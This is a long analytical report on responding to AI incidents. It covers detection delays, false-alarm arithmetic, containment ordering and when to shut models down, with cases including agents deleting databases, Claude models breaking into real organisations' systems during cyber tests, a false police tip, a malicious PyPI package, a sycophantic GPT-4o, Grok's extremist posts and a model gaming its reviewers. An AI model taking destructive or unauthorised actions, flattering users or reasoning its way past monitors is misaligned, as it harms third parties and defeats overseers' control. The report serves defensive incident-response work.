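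Deletion destroys something at once, whereas published weights may do no harm for months, or ever. The developer, however, immediately loses the power to shut the model off. If someone later finds a dangerous use for it, there may be no time T at which the harm stops. Responders can still lower the rate of harm by protecting its targets, for example by repairing software flaws that the model can exploit. But the developer's best chance to prevent the harm is before it publishes the weights.

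### Harm that continues after the fix

The formula covers harm only up to containment. Some failures also cause harm afterwards, and for these the formula needs another term that depends on how many people or records the failure has already affected and how well they recover.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries reported in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* that changes OpenAI made to ChatGPT in 2025 destabilised some users. An early sign came in March, when company leaders received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. A developer can change a model overnight, but that does not undo a delusion or dependence that has grown over months.

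Some harm of this kind is irreversible. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) describes news reports of suicides by people, often teenagers, who had confided in chatbots, in many cases over thousands of messages. Lawsuits allege that the chatbots lacked adequate safeguards and contributed to mental health problems.

Suppose a chatbot makes 200 more users unhealthily dependent each week, and the developer fixes it after ten weeks. By then 2,000 users are dependent and have spent a total of 10,000 user-weeks dependent. If each takes another 20 weeks to recover, that adds 40,000 user-weeks, so 80% of the harm comes after the fix. Fixing the chatbot a week earlier would prevent 5,900 user-weeks of dependence, and helping users recover three weeks sooner would prevent 6,000. Both matter, but a developer that measured its response only by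 the time to the fix would miss most of the harm.

Corrupted data can follow the same pattern. If an AI tool has been entering errors into medical records since January and staff notice in June, switching it off stops new errors but leaves the old ones in place, along with any decisions that doctors based on them. Backups help less here than after a deletion, because recent copies contain the errors too and restoring an old one would discard months of correct entries.

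### Why the timing differs from cardiac arrest

A cardiac arrest threatens one patient, whose chance of survival without treatment falls close to zero within minutes. Delay therefore does nearly all its harm in those minutes. If nobody has treated the patient for half an hour, another ten minutes usually makes little difference.

AI harm often has no such floor, because new people can keep coming to harm. The faulty chatbot gives as many bad answers in its fortieth hour as in its first, and a failure that is getting worse does more harm in later hours than in early ones. Responders who discover such a failure late therefore have at least as much reason to hurry as if they had found it at once.

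The opening minutes, however, may matter less than they do in medicine. If a chatbot causes harm at a steady rate, a ten-minute delay in stopping it adds about 2% to the total harm over eight hours. In the King County formula, the same delay before any treatment lowers a patient's predicted survival by 55 percentage points. File deletion is closer to the medical pattern, since all the files can be gone within two minutes. Even then, the files may be recoverable, as PocketOS found.

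### The missing timing data

To put real numbers into the model, researchers would need to know when each failure began, when someone detected it, when responders recognised it and when containment took effect. They would also need a consistent measure of harm. Medicine has similar records in the King County data and in registries such as CARES.

Public AI incident databases do not record these times in a usable form. The AI Incident Database's entry on Shumer's files, *Incident 1671* (2026), gives one date but no times for when the deletion began or ended. *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) lists the fields in that database and in another, AIAAIC. Both have a field for when an incident happened, but neither has one for when it was detected or contained. In a third database, run by the intergovernmental organisation OECD,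 the entry *OpenAI GPT-5.6 AI Model Deletes User Files and Databases, Causing Data Loss* classifies the harm, its severity and the groups affected, but does not give response times.

Some entries mention times in their descriptions, but these can be unreliable. The AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) refers to a 30-hour outage. In Crane's post, 30 hours is how long he had waited for an answer about recovery, and his customers were already working from the old backup. Accounts of Shumer's case also differ on who stopped the deletion. According to the AI Incident Database, Shumer did, but the agent wrote in a message quoted by 鹭羽 that it had stopped the deletion itself.

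These databases rely heavily on news reports, which is part of the problem. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that they lack activity logs, the most likely source of exact times. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, notes that they miss unreported cases and over-represent large, English-speaking companies. According to Mengesha and colleagues, they also favour sudden, dramatic events over slow and diffuse ones. The evidence is therefore likely to be thinnest for delayed harm.

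Harm is also hard to compare. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for cases in which chatbots encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, in conversations with US users seeking support. The two matching entries from 2024 contained two cases, while the 12 from 2025 contained between 10,014 and 110,025, because a few covered large numbers of users. A regression that counted each entry as one incident would be meaningless.

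Records of ordinary outages are much better. *CloudIR-Bench* (2026) collects 950 public incident reports from Microsoft's Azure, Google Cloud, Google Workspace, GitHub and Atlassian, each with a start and end time. But the start time is when the failure was detected, so even these reports do not show how long it went unnoticed.

Companies also keep more detailed records privately. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) used Microsoft's internal data from June 2020 to February 2024. Generative AI incidents took an average of 1.12 time units to mitigate, about 70% longer than the 0.65 for other cloud services. Microsoft's policy did not allow the researchers to publish the actual times, so the difference could be minutes or days. About 85% of the severe incidents they studied were performance problems or failed deployments,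 which may not resemble cases where a model harms its users.

Thapa and colleagues propose judging AI systems in critical infrastructure partly by the time from detection to containment. If operators measured and published this time, researchers could begin to estimate how much harm slow containment causes. This measure would still leave out the time before detection, which was the longest delay in the chatbot example.

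## Detecting a failure and recognising it as an incident

When someone collapses in front of a witness, detection and recognition are seconds apart, and one person usually does both. After an AI failure, the two steps can be months apart. The first sign may appear in a spam folder, at a customer service desk or in an unopened log, and anyone who sees it often cannot tell that an AI model was involved.

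### Where the first sign comes from

Automated monitors are the fastest source, and the only one that can check every conversation. But they detect only what their builders designed them to look for. Microsoft warns that standard security monitoring misses unusual patterns in a model's output, unexpected behaviour after an update, and changes in how confident the safety classifiers are (the programs that sort text into acceptable and harmful). A gap in a classifier can let through thousands of harmful outputs before a reviewer sees the first.

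Staff sometimes notice things that nobody thought to monitor. In February 2026, staff at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, saw that a model in training kept writing notes to "the reviewer", even on tasks that mentioned no reviewer. They took this as a sign that the model was learning to game its training, and reverted to a version from before the notes appeared. They lost three days of training as a result, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

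Users and victims quickly report harm they can see, as the founder of PocketOS did when his database disappeared. They are much less useful for detecting hidden harm. For example, two companies whose systems Claude models entered in 2026 noticed nothing until Anthropic contacted them. Microsoft advises watching for sudden rises in user reports, but expects purpose-built monitoring to detect problems sooner.

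Outsiders who study models are another source. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, reported on 4 August 2026 that Claude Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond the scope of one of its tests. A rival's misfortune can also be a sign. Anthropic began searching its own records after OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The experts consulted by Gekker and colleagues ranked the sharing of information about incidents second in importance among AI security priorities, and this case supports them. (Gekker works for Irregular, the company that built the tests in which Anthropic then found its own incidents.)

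### From a sign to a declared incident

Triage is a quick first sort of these signs by urgency. The person doing it has to judge whether a report is credible, whether the harm is continuing and who is exposed to it. Most reports will turn out to be minor, so that person also has to decide which ones to examine further.

Responders next rate the incident's severity. Computer security teams often do this by counting the records affected, which works badly for AI. Microsoft compares a model that gives inaccurate medical guidance with one that gets trivia wrong. The two errors may look identical in a log, but the first could injure someone. Microsoft therefore wants ratings to reflect the field in which the model is working, the people affected and the nature of the content. It concedes that the extra categories complicate triage and confuse responders who have not been trained to use them.

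Escalation means passing a warning sign to someone with more knowledge or authority. It matters because the evidence is often split between teams, leaving each with too little to recognise an incident. A support agent who reads one odd complaint may not know that 20 others arrived that morning, while the engineer who updated the model the night before may never see any of them. Microsoft recommends written triggers for escalation, and channels between engineers, security staff, lawyers and customer support that have been tested in advance. It also recommends that people be able to raise an alarm without fear for their own position.

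Finally, somebody has to declare an incident. That person needs to be reachable at night and free to declare one before the cause is confirmed. If only a senior executive can declare an incident, and the executive wants a confirmed cause first, the response will be late however good the monitoring is.

### The false tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 Claude Haiku 4.5 filled in a form on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. The form falsely indicated that the sender might have information about an unsolved murder. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic had set the model to invent example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out.

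The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to the police. The system worked in that it kept a bad tip away from detectives, but nobody reading a spam folder could have known that an AI developer's test had reached a police website.

Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*. That was 81 days after the tip. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a TechCrunch report that Anthropic took more than two months to discover it. If that is right, detection took at least 62 of the 81 days, and Anthropic told the police at most 19 days later.

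Landymore (2026) reported in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that the police complained they had heard nothing for months. Their statement also said that unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families", and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes several kinds of unintended action, including submitting sensitive forms on real websites. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local agencies. Anthropic notified each agency and briefed the White House. It judged that the cases had minimal real-world impact.

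Anthropic rated the tip by its consequences, which were trivial, while the police considered its subject and what might have happened if the spam filter had let it through. Detectives could then have spent weeks on a false lead before Anthropic knew there was anything to correct. The filter kept the harm small, and Anthropic responded too late to make any difference.

*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic also cut live web access for its internal evaluations. The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026) says the restriction will last until the company is confident that it can monitor and control its agents. It also says that Anthropic found the new cases during a review of its models' activity that began in July.

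### Four break-ins that went unnoticed

That July review had already found a more serious problem, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests. According to the test instructions, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left the connection open.

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff began reading transcripts, the records of what a model wrote and did in each run, on 23 July. The same day they found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and they stopped all cybersecurity evaluations. On 24 July they identified three incidents among 141,006 runs. They notified Irregular and the affected organisations on 27 July, although one of the three was hard to reach, and published their account on 30 July.

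The search had missed a set of transcripts, which staff found in August while preparing records for METR, an independent organisation that was going to investigate the incidents. The transcripts contained a fourth case, which Anthropic disclosed on 9 September in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

| Model | When it happened | When Anthropic found it | How Anthropic found it |
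|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | April 2026 or later | 24 July | Review of 141,006 runs |
| Claude Mythos 5 | April 2026 or later | 24 July | Same review |
| Internal research model | April 2026 or later | 24 July | Same review |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | January 2026 | August | Scan of transcripts that the review had missed |

The earliest of the three incidents discovered in July had gone unnoticed for at least 12 weeks, and the January incident for at least six months. Once staff suspected a problem, they stopped the tests within a day.

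In all four Opus 4.7 runs, the model's written reasoning eventually acknowledged that the target was a real system. The internal research model reached the same conclusion about its target and stopped. Anthropic had the transcripts but didn't learn of either case until July, because it generally ran automated reviews on only a sample, after the tests had finished.

A sign of the failure also appeared outside the company. Mythos 5 had published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's security system detected the package and removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 systems had installed it. Apparently nobody connected the package to an AI test until Anthropic did so after its review.

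The delay may have done further harm, even though the runs were long over by July. All four incidents occurred in tests built by the same company, with internet access left open by mistake. If someone had found the January incident within a few weeks, a check of the other test environments might have prevented the three that followed.

### Why model failures are hard to spot

A server that crashes usually produces an error message, but a chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a medicine writes as fluently as when it gives the right one. A user who needs to ask for the dose probably can't tell that the answer is wrong, so they may never report it. A monitor that looks for slow or failed requests will record a success.

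A model's explanation of its own behaviour can be just as misleading. Anthropic tested several kinds of monitor on the July incidents. One kind, which reads the model's reasoning after a run and looks for sabotage or extreme recklessness, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's reasoning that its surroundings were simulated. The company's new live monitors, which can block an action before it happens, caught the behaviour reliably. However, Anthropic already understood these incidents, so the tests are weaker evidence of how the monitors would handle new kinds of failure.

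Behaviour also varies between runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of AISI's 43 runs, or 21%. If each run independently carries that risk, a tester who tries the same exercise five times has a 31% chance of seeing no unsanctioned actions. After ten runs the chance is still almost 10%. For a failure that occurs once in 1,000 runs, a tester needs about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing it.

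A single reassuring transcript can be a fluke. When Anthropic restarted the internal research model from points in its transcript, the model usually continued the attack it had originally abandoned.

Privacy rules limit what investigators can review. Microsoft notes that systems designed to protect privacy keep less evidence by default, and recommends deciding what to log before an incident occurs. Some business customers want the developer to keep none of their data, an arrangement called zero data retention. Kovacs (2026), in *Anthropic Details Response to Security Incidents, Unveils Enterprise Safeguards*, describes a system that combines zero data retention with automated monitoring for misuse.

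Live monitoring can replace some of what stored logs provide, but it has to detect a failure the first time. Anthropic found its four incidents only because it had kept the transcripts and could search them again once it knew what to look for. It could not have done the same review on customer conversations that nobody had stored. Customers cannot have full privacy while investigators have full records, so some failures in private use will probably never be found.

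### Why most alarms are false

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms when real failures are rare. Suppose a monitor checks a million conversations a day, and one in 100,000 contains a real failure. If it flags 90% of the real failures and 0.1% of the harmless conversations, it raises 9 correct alarms and about 1,000 false ones each day. These figures are invented, but a monitor with these error rates would be a good one.

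There are ten real failures a day, and the monitor flags nine. It also flags 0.1% of the 999,990 harmless conversations, which is about 1,000. So of 1,009 alarms, only nine are real, or 0.9%. In general,

share of alarms that are real = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the proportion of conversations with a real failure, d is the proportion of real failures that the monitor flags, and f is the proportion of harmless conversations that it flags by mistake. When p is much smaller than f, false alarms dominate, even if the monitor never misses a failure.

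Suppose a person needs six minutes to check each alarm. Ten reviewers working eight hours a day can check 800, so 209 alarms are left over every day. After 30 days the backlog is 6,270. If the reviewers take alarms in order, a real failure that the monitor detects within seconds that day will wait almost eight days before a reviewer sees it and can recognise it as an incident.

The table shows what different improvements would do.

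| Monitor | Real failures flagged a day | False alarms a day | Share of alarms that are real | Hours of review a day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% | 101 |
| Flags every real failure | 10 | 1,000 | 1.0% | 101 |
| One-tenth as many false alarms | 9 | 100 | 8% | 11 |
| Second monitor checks each alarm | 8.6 | 20 | 30% | 3 |

The last row assumes that the second monitor passes on 95% of the real failures and 2% of the false alarms. One person can then check everything on the day it arrives, but the two monitors together miss about 1.5 real failures a day instead of one. The calculation also assumes that the second monitor does not make the same mistakes as the first, which is doubtful if both read the same persuasive reasoning.

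Anthropic used a two-stage search of this kind when it widened its review to about 481 million transcripts. The first stage flagged 9.2 million (1.9%) that showed signs of internet access. Claude then reviewed those, and the search found the four incidents already known and no others as severe. That is one incident for every 2.3 million flagged transcripts. People would have needed 920,000 hours to read the flagged transcripts at six minutes each.

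False alarms can also make reviewers less careful, because someone who has seen 100 in a row has good reason to expect another. Anthropic found that human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings about flawed training environments as false positives, so those environments stayed in use too long. Anthropic does not say why the warnings were dismissed, but its reviewers were also struggling to keep up with the number of problems. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

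By the same arithmetic, an alarm is more likely to be correct where failures are more common. If one conversation in 100 contained a real failure, 90% of the original monitor's alarms would be correct. Cybersecurity tests are closer to this case than ordinary chat is, because they reward persistence in getting around obstacles. An alarm during such a test therefore deserves a faster response than the same alarm during a conversation about recipes.

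### Acting on suspicion

A bystander can call an ambulance or use an automated defibrillator without knowing why the patient collapsed. People responding to an AI incident similarly need to be free to act before they can explain what went wrong.

How early responders have to act depends on how quickly the harm is done. Each run in the four Anthropic incidents involved roughly 10 to 34 hours of active work, so someone alerted in the first hour could have stopped most of it, while a review at the end of the week would have been too late to stop any. The PyPI package did its damage in about an hour, which leaves little time for an alarm to wait in a queue and for people to meet and decide what to do.

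Anthropic's new monitor for test environments contains a suspected failure before a person judges whether it is an incident. If it detects an attempt to escape or unexpected internet access, it blocks the action, ends the task and then alerts a person. This works better in a test, where a false alarm wastes little more than one run, than in a service that many people rely on.

The explanation can take much longer. On 30 July Anthropic said its three incidents were closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, meaning that the fault lay more in the test setup than in the models' conduct. By 9 September, after further experiments, it had changed its mind and concluded that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. It said it should not have relied so heavily on what the models said they believed, and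 that its wish to disclose quickly had limited the first analysis. It still could not identify a single root cause.

None of this would have changed the decision to stop the tests on 23 July, because a suspicion that the internet connection was open was reason enough to stop. The mistake was to offer an explanation so early. Microsoft advises saying what is known and what work is under way. Had Anthropic done that, it could have disclosed just as quickly and had less to correct.

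Waiting for a full explanation can delay telling those affected. After one of its agents breached a statistics portal belonging to Australia's Medicare system, OpenAI took a month to tell the government. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) reports that the company later admitted it should have shared its preliminary findings instead of finishing its investigation first.

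## What to contain first and what can wait

A developer that suspects a failure can stop one task, withdraw the whole model or do something in between. The measures that work fastest and are easiest to undo are sensible first steps, because responders can take them on a suspicion and quickly reverse them if the suspicion was wrong. Measures that interrupt many people need stronger evidence, unless the possible harm is severe.

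### Nine actions in order of urgency

The order in this table suits a failure by an AI agent, a model that acts through tools such as a web browser or a database. Most of the times listed are estimates, because developers rarely publish them, and the last column is a proposal. A system prompt is the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation. Locking the weights means preventing anyone from copying the model's files or loading them onto another machine.

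| Action | Time to take effect | What it leaves running | How reversible it is | Who can order it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop running tasks | Seconds | New tasks, and anything the agent has started on other systems | Tasks can restart, but unfinished work may be lost | Automatic monitor, user or on-call engineer |
| Revoke credentials and tool access | Seconds to minutes | The model itself, which can still produce text | Easy, but other programs that share the credentials stop working too | Automatic monitor or on-call engineer |
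| Cut network connections | Minutes | Local programs, and sometimes connections that are already open | Easy | Automatic monitor or on-call engineer |
| Save logs and system state | Minutes to hours | Everything | Nothing to reverse | On-call engineer |
| Restrict a feature or group of users | Minutes | The faulty model, for everyone else | Easy | Incident lead |
| Add a filter or change the system prompt | Minutes to hours | The faulty model, for any request the change does not catch | Easy, but new wording can cause new faults | Incident lead, after a colleague's check |
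| Roll back the model | Minutes to a day or more | An earlier version, with its own faults | Easy if the developer keeps the newer version | Head of the service |
| Withdraw the model | Minutes | Copies that others hold, and harmful material already published | Easy technically, but users have no service in the meantime | Senior executive, or the incident lead in an emergency |
| Lock the weights | Minutes to hours | Copies already on servers or in a thief's hands | Easy | Head of security |

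Responders stop the running tasks first because an agent's next action may be irreversible. The agent may start again, or another program may restart it on a schedule, so they next take away the credentials and tools it would need. This can disrupt other work. The PocketOS agent deleted a database using a key that its owner also used to manage web addresses, so revoking the key would have interrupted that work.

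Cutting the network stops whatever the first two steps missed, though perhaps not immediately. AWS's *Source containment*, a guide for customers of Amazon's cloud service, warns that changing a server's firewall rules blocks new connections but leaves existing ones open, so an agent halfway through uploading a file could finish.

Dehghantanha and Homayoun (2026), in *SoK: The Attack Surface of Agentic AI*, recommend building stop mechanisms into an agent before anyone uses it. Operators should be able to revoke its credentials, block its outgoing traffic, freeze its queue of waiting tasks and shut down the isolated environments it runs in. The stop must also work without waiting for the agent to finish a risky action. Dehghantanha and Homayoun propose drills to measure how long containment takes. Staff trigger a harmless incident, such as a prompt that sends the agent into an endless loop,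 and time the automatic shutdown.

Saving the logs doesn't stop any harm, so it can usually wait until the agent has stopped, but it has to come before any step that would erase them.

The next four actions matter most when the harm comes from what a model writes. Restricting a feature comes before adding a filter because responders can do it before they know what the bad requests look like. If a chatbot is giving dangerous medical advice, they can switch off medical answers at once, whereas to add a filter someone must first describe the fault and test the description. The gap between the two is small, and Microsoft puts both in the first hour. A rollback removes the fault if an earlier version without it exists. Withdrawing the model may be quicker than a rollback, but it comes later because everyone loses the service.

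AWS's *Containment* repeats the criteria for choosing a containment strategy from NIST's 2012 guide. Most of them cover the same things as the table: the possible damage, the need to preserve evidence, the effect on the service, the time and resources required, and whether the measure fully or only partly contains the problem. The last criterion is how long the measure should stay in place. An emergency workaround might be removed after four hours, and a temporary one after two weeks. Expiry dates could also be useful for AI model filters, because people are less likely to mistake a filter for a repair if someone has to renew it.

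### When the order changes

A chatbot without tools has no credentials to revoke and no files to delete, so responders start with the restriction or the filter. If the model is giving out something as dangerous as workable instructions for a weapon, they withdraw it first and then look for a narrower measure. If somebody may be stealing the weights, responders lock them first instead of last, because they can't recall a stolen copy.

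The order also depends on who is responding. A deployer can take most of the early steps within its own product and can stop using the model. It can roll the model back only if the developer still offers an earlier version. When an agent is acting on other people's systems, as OpenAI's models did at Hugging Face in July 2026, the developer's best option is to cut the agent's access to the outside world, because the developer cannot restrict features on a system that belongs to someone else.

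### Who decides to shut a model down

Anyone on duty should be able to pause a task, but withdrawing a model is a business decision as well as a technical one. Google notes in its guide to handling security crises that executives typically make decisions this large, with advice from the incident commander. It makes an exception for extremely risky situations, such as switching off a power grid's control system to prevent a catastrophe.

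AI developers' published safety policies leave much of this open. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored 12 companies' policies against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Seven companies scored 10% or less on whether the policy names someone responsible for each risk. None scored above 50% for a commitment to stop development when safeguards fall short. OpenAI promised to halt further development at a critical level of capability but did not address withdrawing a model already in use. xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok, wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were serious enough.

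The scores measure what companies had put in writing, so their actual practice may be better. Microsoft's safety policy scored 10% or less on escalation, for instance, but its separate guidance on AI incidents calls for an owner at each stage of the response and a decision tree for containment. Still, when a policy is vague, an engineer who sees a problem at three in the morning loses time working out who is allowed to switch off the model.

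### The rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. Staff watched early use for two days, and by Sunday it was clear that something was wrong. Late on Sunday they changed the system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday they began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours because they wanted to keep the service stable and avoid new problems. The Decoder (2025) reported that free users had the old version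 back overnight, and that paying users were due to follow later on Tuesday.

OpenAI did not publish a measure of how much the new prompt helped, but a hypothetical example shows how much such a stopgap can reduce harm. Suppose the prompt halved the harm from midnight on Sunday night, and the rollback moved users to the old version at an even pace between noon on Monday and noon on Tuesday. Without the prompt change, the harm over those 36 hours would have equaled 24 hours of harm at the full rate. Half of that would have come in the 12 hours before the rollback began, and half during the rollback, as the number of affected users fell to zero. The prompt change would have reduced the total to the equivalent of 12 full-rate hours. Making the change on Saturday night instead would have prevented the equivalent of another 12.

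The stopgap did not depend on a correct diagnosis. *A comparison of ChatGPT/GPT-4o's previous and current system prompts* (Willison, 2025) quotes OpenAI's Aidan McLaughlin as saying that the original system message had had unintended effects and that the company had "found an antidote". In a fuller account on 2 May, OpenAI attributed the problem to training instead. Several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial, but together they had probably weakened the main reward signal that kept sycophancy in check. If OpenAI had relied on the antidote alone, the sycophancy trained into the model would have remained.

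### Grok's 16 hours

At about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July 2025, xAI updated code that supplied instructions to Grok's account on the social network X. The update accidentally restored old instructions that made the bot echo the posts it was answering, including extremist ones. Grok praised Hitler, at one point called itself "MechaHitler", and sometimes made Nazi references unprompted. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's confirmation that the update was live for 16 hours before the company disabled the bot, which puts the shutdown at around 3 p.m. on 8 July.

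xAI's staff noticed the posts that morning and began to investigate, so at least three of the 16 hours passed between the first sighting and the shutdown. They tested the instructions piece by piece and traced the behaviour to three passages. One told the bot not to fear offending people who are politically correct, and the other two told it to match the tone of a post and reply like a human.

Finding those passages was necessary for the repair, but containment did not have to wait for it. A doubtful alarm can justify some checking before a shutdown, but anyone who read these posts could see that the failure was real, even though its cause was unknown. The interruption was also a modest inconvenience, since people could go an afternoon without a bot that replies to posts.

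Turning Grok off left its earlier posts online. Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reports that xAI was still removing them that evening and had also acted to block hate speech before Grok posted it. When a model publishes its output, containment has to include deleting what is already online.

The Grok incident also shows why changing a system prompt in a hurry is risky. A few lines of instructions were enough to cause this failure, and a stopgap prompt could cause another. Responders should at least test it quickly on ordinary requests before it reaches millions of people.

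### How far the comparison with CPR holds

OpenAI's response resembles the middle of the chain of survival. The new system prompt reduced the harm while staff prepared the rollback, much as CPR keeps some blood moving until a defibrillator arrives. The rollback then replaced the faulty version with a working model.

Unlike a defibrillator, which works instantly once it reaches the patient, GPT-4o's rollback took about a day. A slow rollback makes the stopgap more valuable because the stopgap has to cover more hours.

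CPR also makes the shock more likely to succeed, but a system prompt doesn't help a rollback work. OpenAI's prompt was useful only because it prevented harm before the rollback. So AI responders lose less than medical responders do by skipping the stopgap when the real fix is minutes away. If a developer can restore the previous version in five minutes, it has little reason to spend an hour writing a filter.

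### When to contain before confirming

Waiting for confirmation exposes people to harm if the failure is real. Acting at once interrupts the service for nothing if it is not. A simple rule compares the two:

contain before confirming if p × h × t > C

Here p is the probability that the failure is real, h is the harm per hour if it is, t is the number of hours needed to confirm it, and C is the cost of interrupting the service during that time. Harm and cost must be in the same unit. The examples use dollars, although people could dispute any exchange rate between injuries and lost business.

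Suppose a monitor estimates a 30% chance that a chatbot is recommending wrong doses of medicine. If it is, it causes harm valued at $20,000 an hour, and staff need three hours to check. The expected harm from waiting is 0.3 × $20,000 × 3, or $18,000. Withdrawing the chatbot for those three hours would cost $50,000, which is more than the expected harm, so under the rule staff would leave it running while they check.

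Responders can also choose actions other than withdrawal. If an action stops only a share s of the harm, the left side of the rule becomes s × p × h × t. The table applies this to three actions, and the last column shows how likely the failure must be before each action is worth taking.

| Action | Share of harm stopped | Expected harm prevented | Cost of interruption | Net benefit | Worth taking if p is above |
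|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filter out some dosage questions | 40% | $7,200 | $500 | $6,700 | 2% |
| Switch off medical answers | 80% | $14,400 | $4,000 | $10,400 | 8% |
| Withdraw the chatbot | 100% | $18,000 | $50,000 | −$32,000 | 83% |

Switching off medical answers is the best of the three, even if staff are certain that the failure is real, because withdrawal would cost an extra $46,000 and prevent only another $12,000 of harm. At a probability of 30%, withdrawal becomes the better choice only when the harm exceeds about $256,000 an hour. So a developer that can restrict single features can act on much weaker evidence than one that can only turn everything off.

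The calculation is often easier for an agent. If its next command has a 5% chance of destroying $200,000 worth of data, the expected loss is $10,000, while pausing it for ten minutes so somebody can look might cost $20. Because the loss would be immediate, the $200,000 replaces h × t, and the pause is worthwhile at any probability above 0.01%. Harm that grows also needs a different figure from h × t. In the earlier example, where harm doubled every two hours, multiplying the initial hourly rate by four would give less than half the harm done during a four-hour check.

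If an interruption costs a steady amount per hour, the time needed to confirm the incident, t, doesn't affect the decision, because a longer check prolongs both the potential harm and the interruption. Containment is then worthwhile only if the expected harm per hour, p × h, is greater than the hourly cost of interruption. When most of the cost comes at the start, a longer check favours containment. Suppose stopping a long agent run wastes $3,000 of work and then costs $200 an hour, while the expected harm is $1,000 an hour. Stopping the run isn't worthwhile if the check takes one hour ($3,200 in costs to avoid $1,000 of expected harm), but it is slightly worthwhile if the check takes four ($3,800 to avoid $4,000).

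A bystander can start CPR on even a modest probability of cardiac arrest, because CPR interrupts nothing the patient was relying on and the harm from intervening, C, is therefore close to zero. Shutting off a popular AI model may harm people who rely on it, such as a pharmacist using it to check a prescription or a hospital using it to sort urgent messages.

Postponing an update also does little harm, because everyone keeps the version they already have. Some of OpenAI's expert testers felt that the new version of GPT-4o was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its automated tests looked good and the few users who tried it liked it. By this rule, the testers' vague doubt could have justified a delay. OpenAI later called the decision wrong and promised to block future releases over such qualitative signals, even when the metrics look good.

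The rule is least reliable when people estimate the numbers it needs. The developer bears most of the cost of interruption and can see it in its own accounts. Much of the harm falls on other people, who have no part in the decision, and nobody knows its size. So a company that estimates both in good faith may still lean towards waiting. One remedy is to set the thresholds before an incident, when nobody is looking at the revenue a shutdown would lose that day.

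### Preserving evidence

Some security specialists object that rapid containment destroys the evidence responders need. If engineers wipe a machine or replace a model within minutes, they may never learn how the failure happened or whom else it affected. According to Google's guide, the company's engineers reverse a bad change that precedes an outage and investigate afterwards, but the guide calls for a full investigation before any repair when an intruder may be in the system. For AI incidents, Microsoft puts containment before investigation.

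These positions conflict less than they seem to, because responders can stop a system without erasing it. Dehghantanha and Homayoun recommend pausing a suspect agent's actions and restricting its network access while keeping its session state. Responders then take a snapshot of its environment and memory, and preserve the conversation and the documents it retrieved. If the agent has been writing its logs to a separate system that it cannot alter, much of the evidence is already safe when the incident begins.

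A faulty model is easier to preserve than most evidence. The developer can take it out of service and keep an exact copy, with its system prompt and settings, for investigators to test later. The circumstances of a particular run are easier to lose, because a second attempt may not reproduce the failure and a missing transcript may be impossible to recover.

Sometimes responders can save the evidence only by letting the harm continue. Copying a large system's memory might take an hour, and an agent could delete a great deal in that time. Responders should then stop the agent and accept losing the evidence, unless that loss is likely to cause greater harm later, for example by hiding which other systems the agent had entered. Nelson and colleagues leave this to judgement, advising responders to balance the need for a quick recovery against the need to observe an attacker or investigate more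 thoroughly.

### Alerting a human attacker

Another objection applies when a person is behind the failure. Someone who has broken into a developer's systems, or who is steering its model towards a crime, will notice losing access. Google warns that a determined attacker may then go quiet, which makes other points of entry harder to find. An attacker who has already achieved their aim may instead destroy as much as possible before leaving. Google therefore lists it as a common mistake to lock accounts before the investigation is complete, or to take systems offline before understanding the full scope of the attack.

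It even advises responders to spend the first five minutes calming down and making a plan, because reviews rarely find that starting a security response five minutes sooner would have helped. By contrast, under the King County formula, five minutes without treatment lowers a cardiac patient's predicted chance of survival by 27.5 percentage points.

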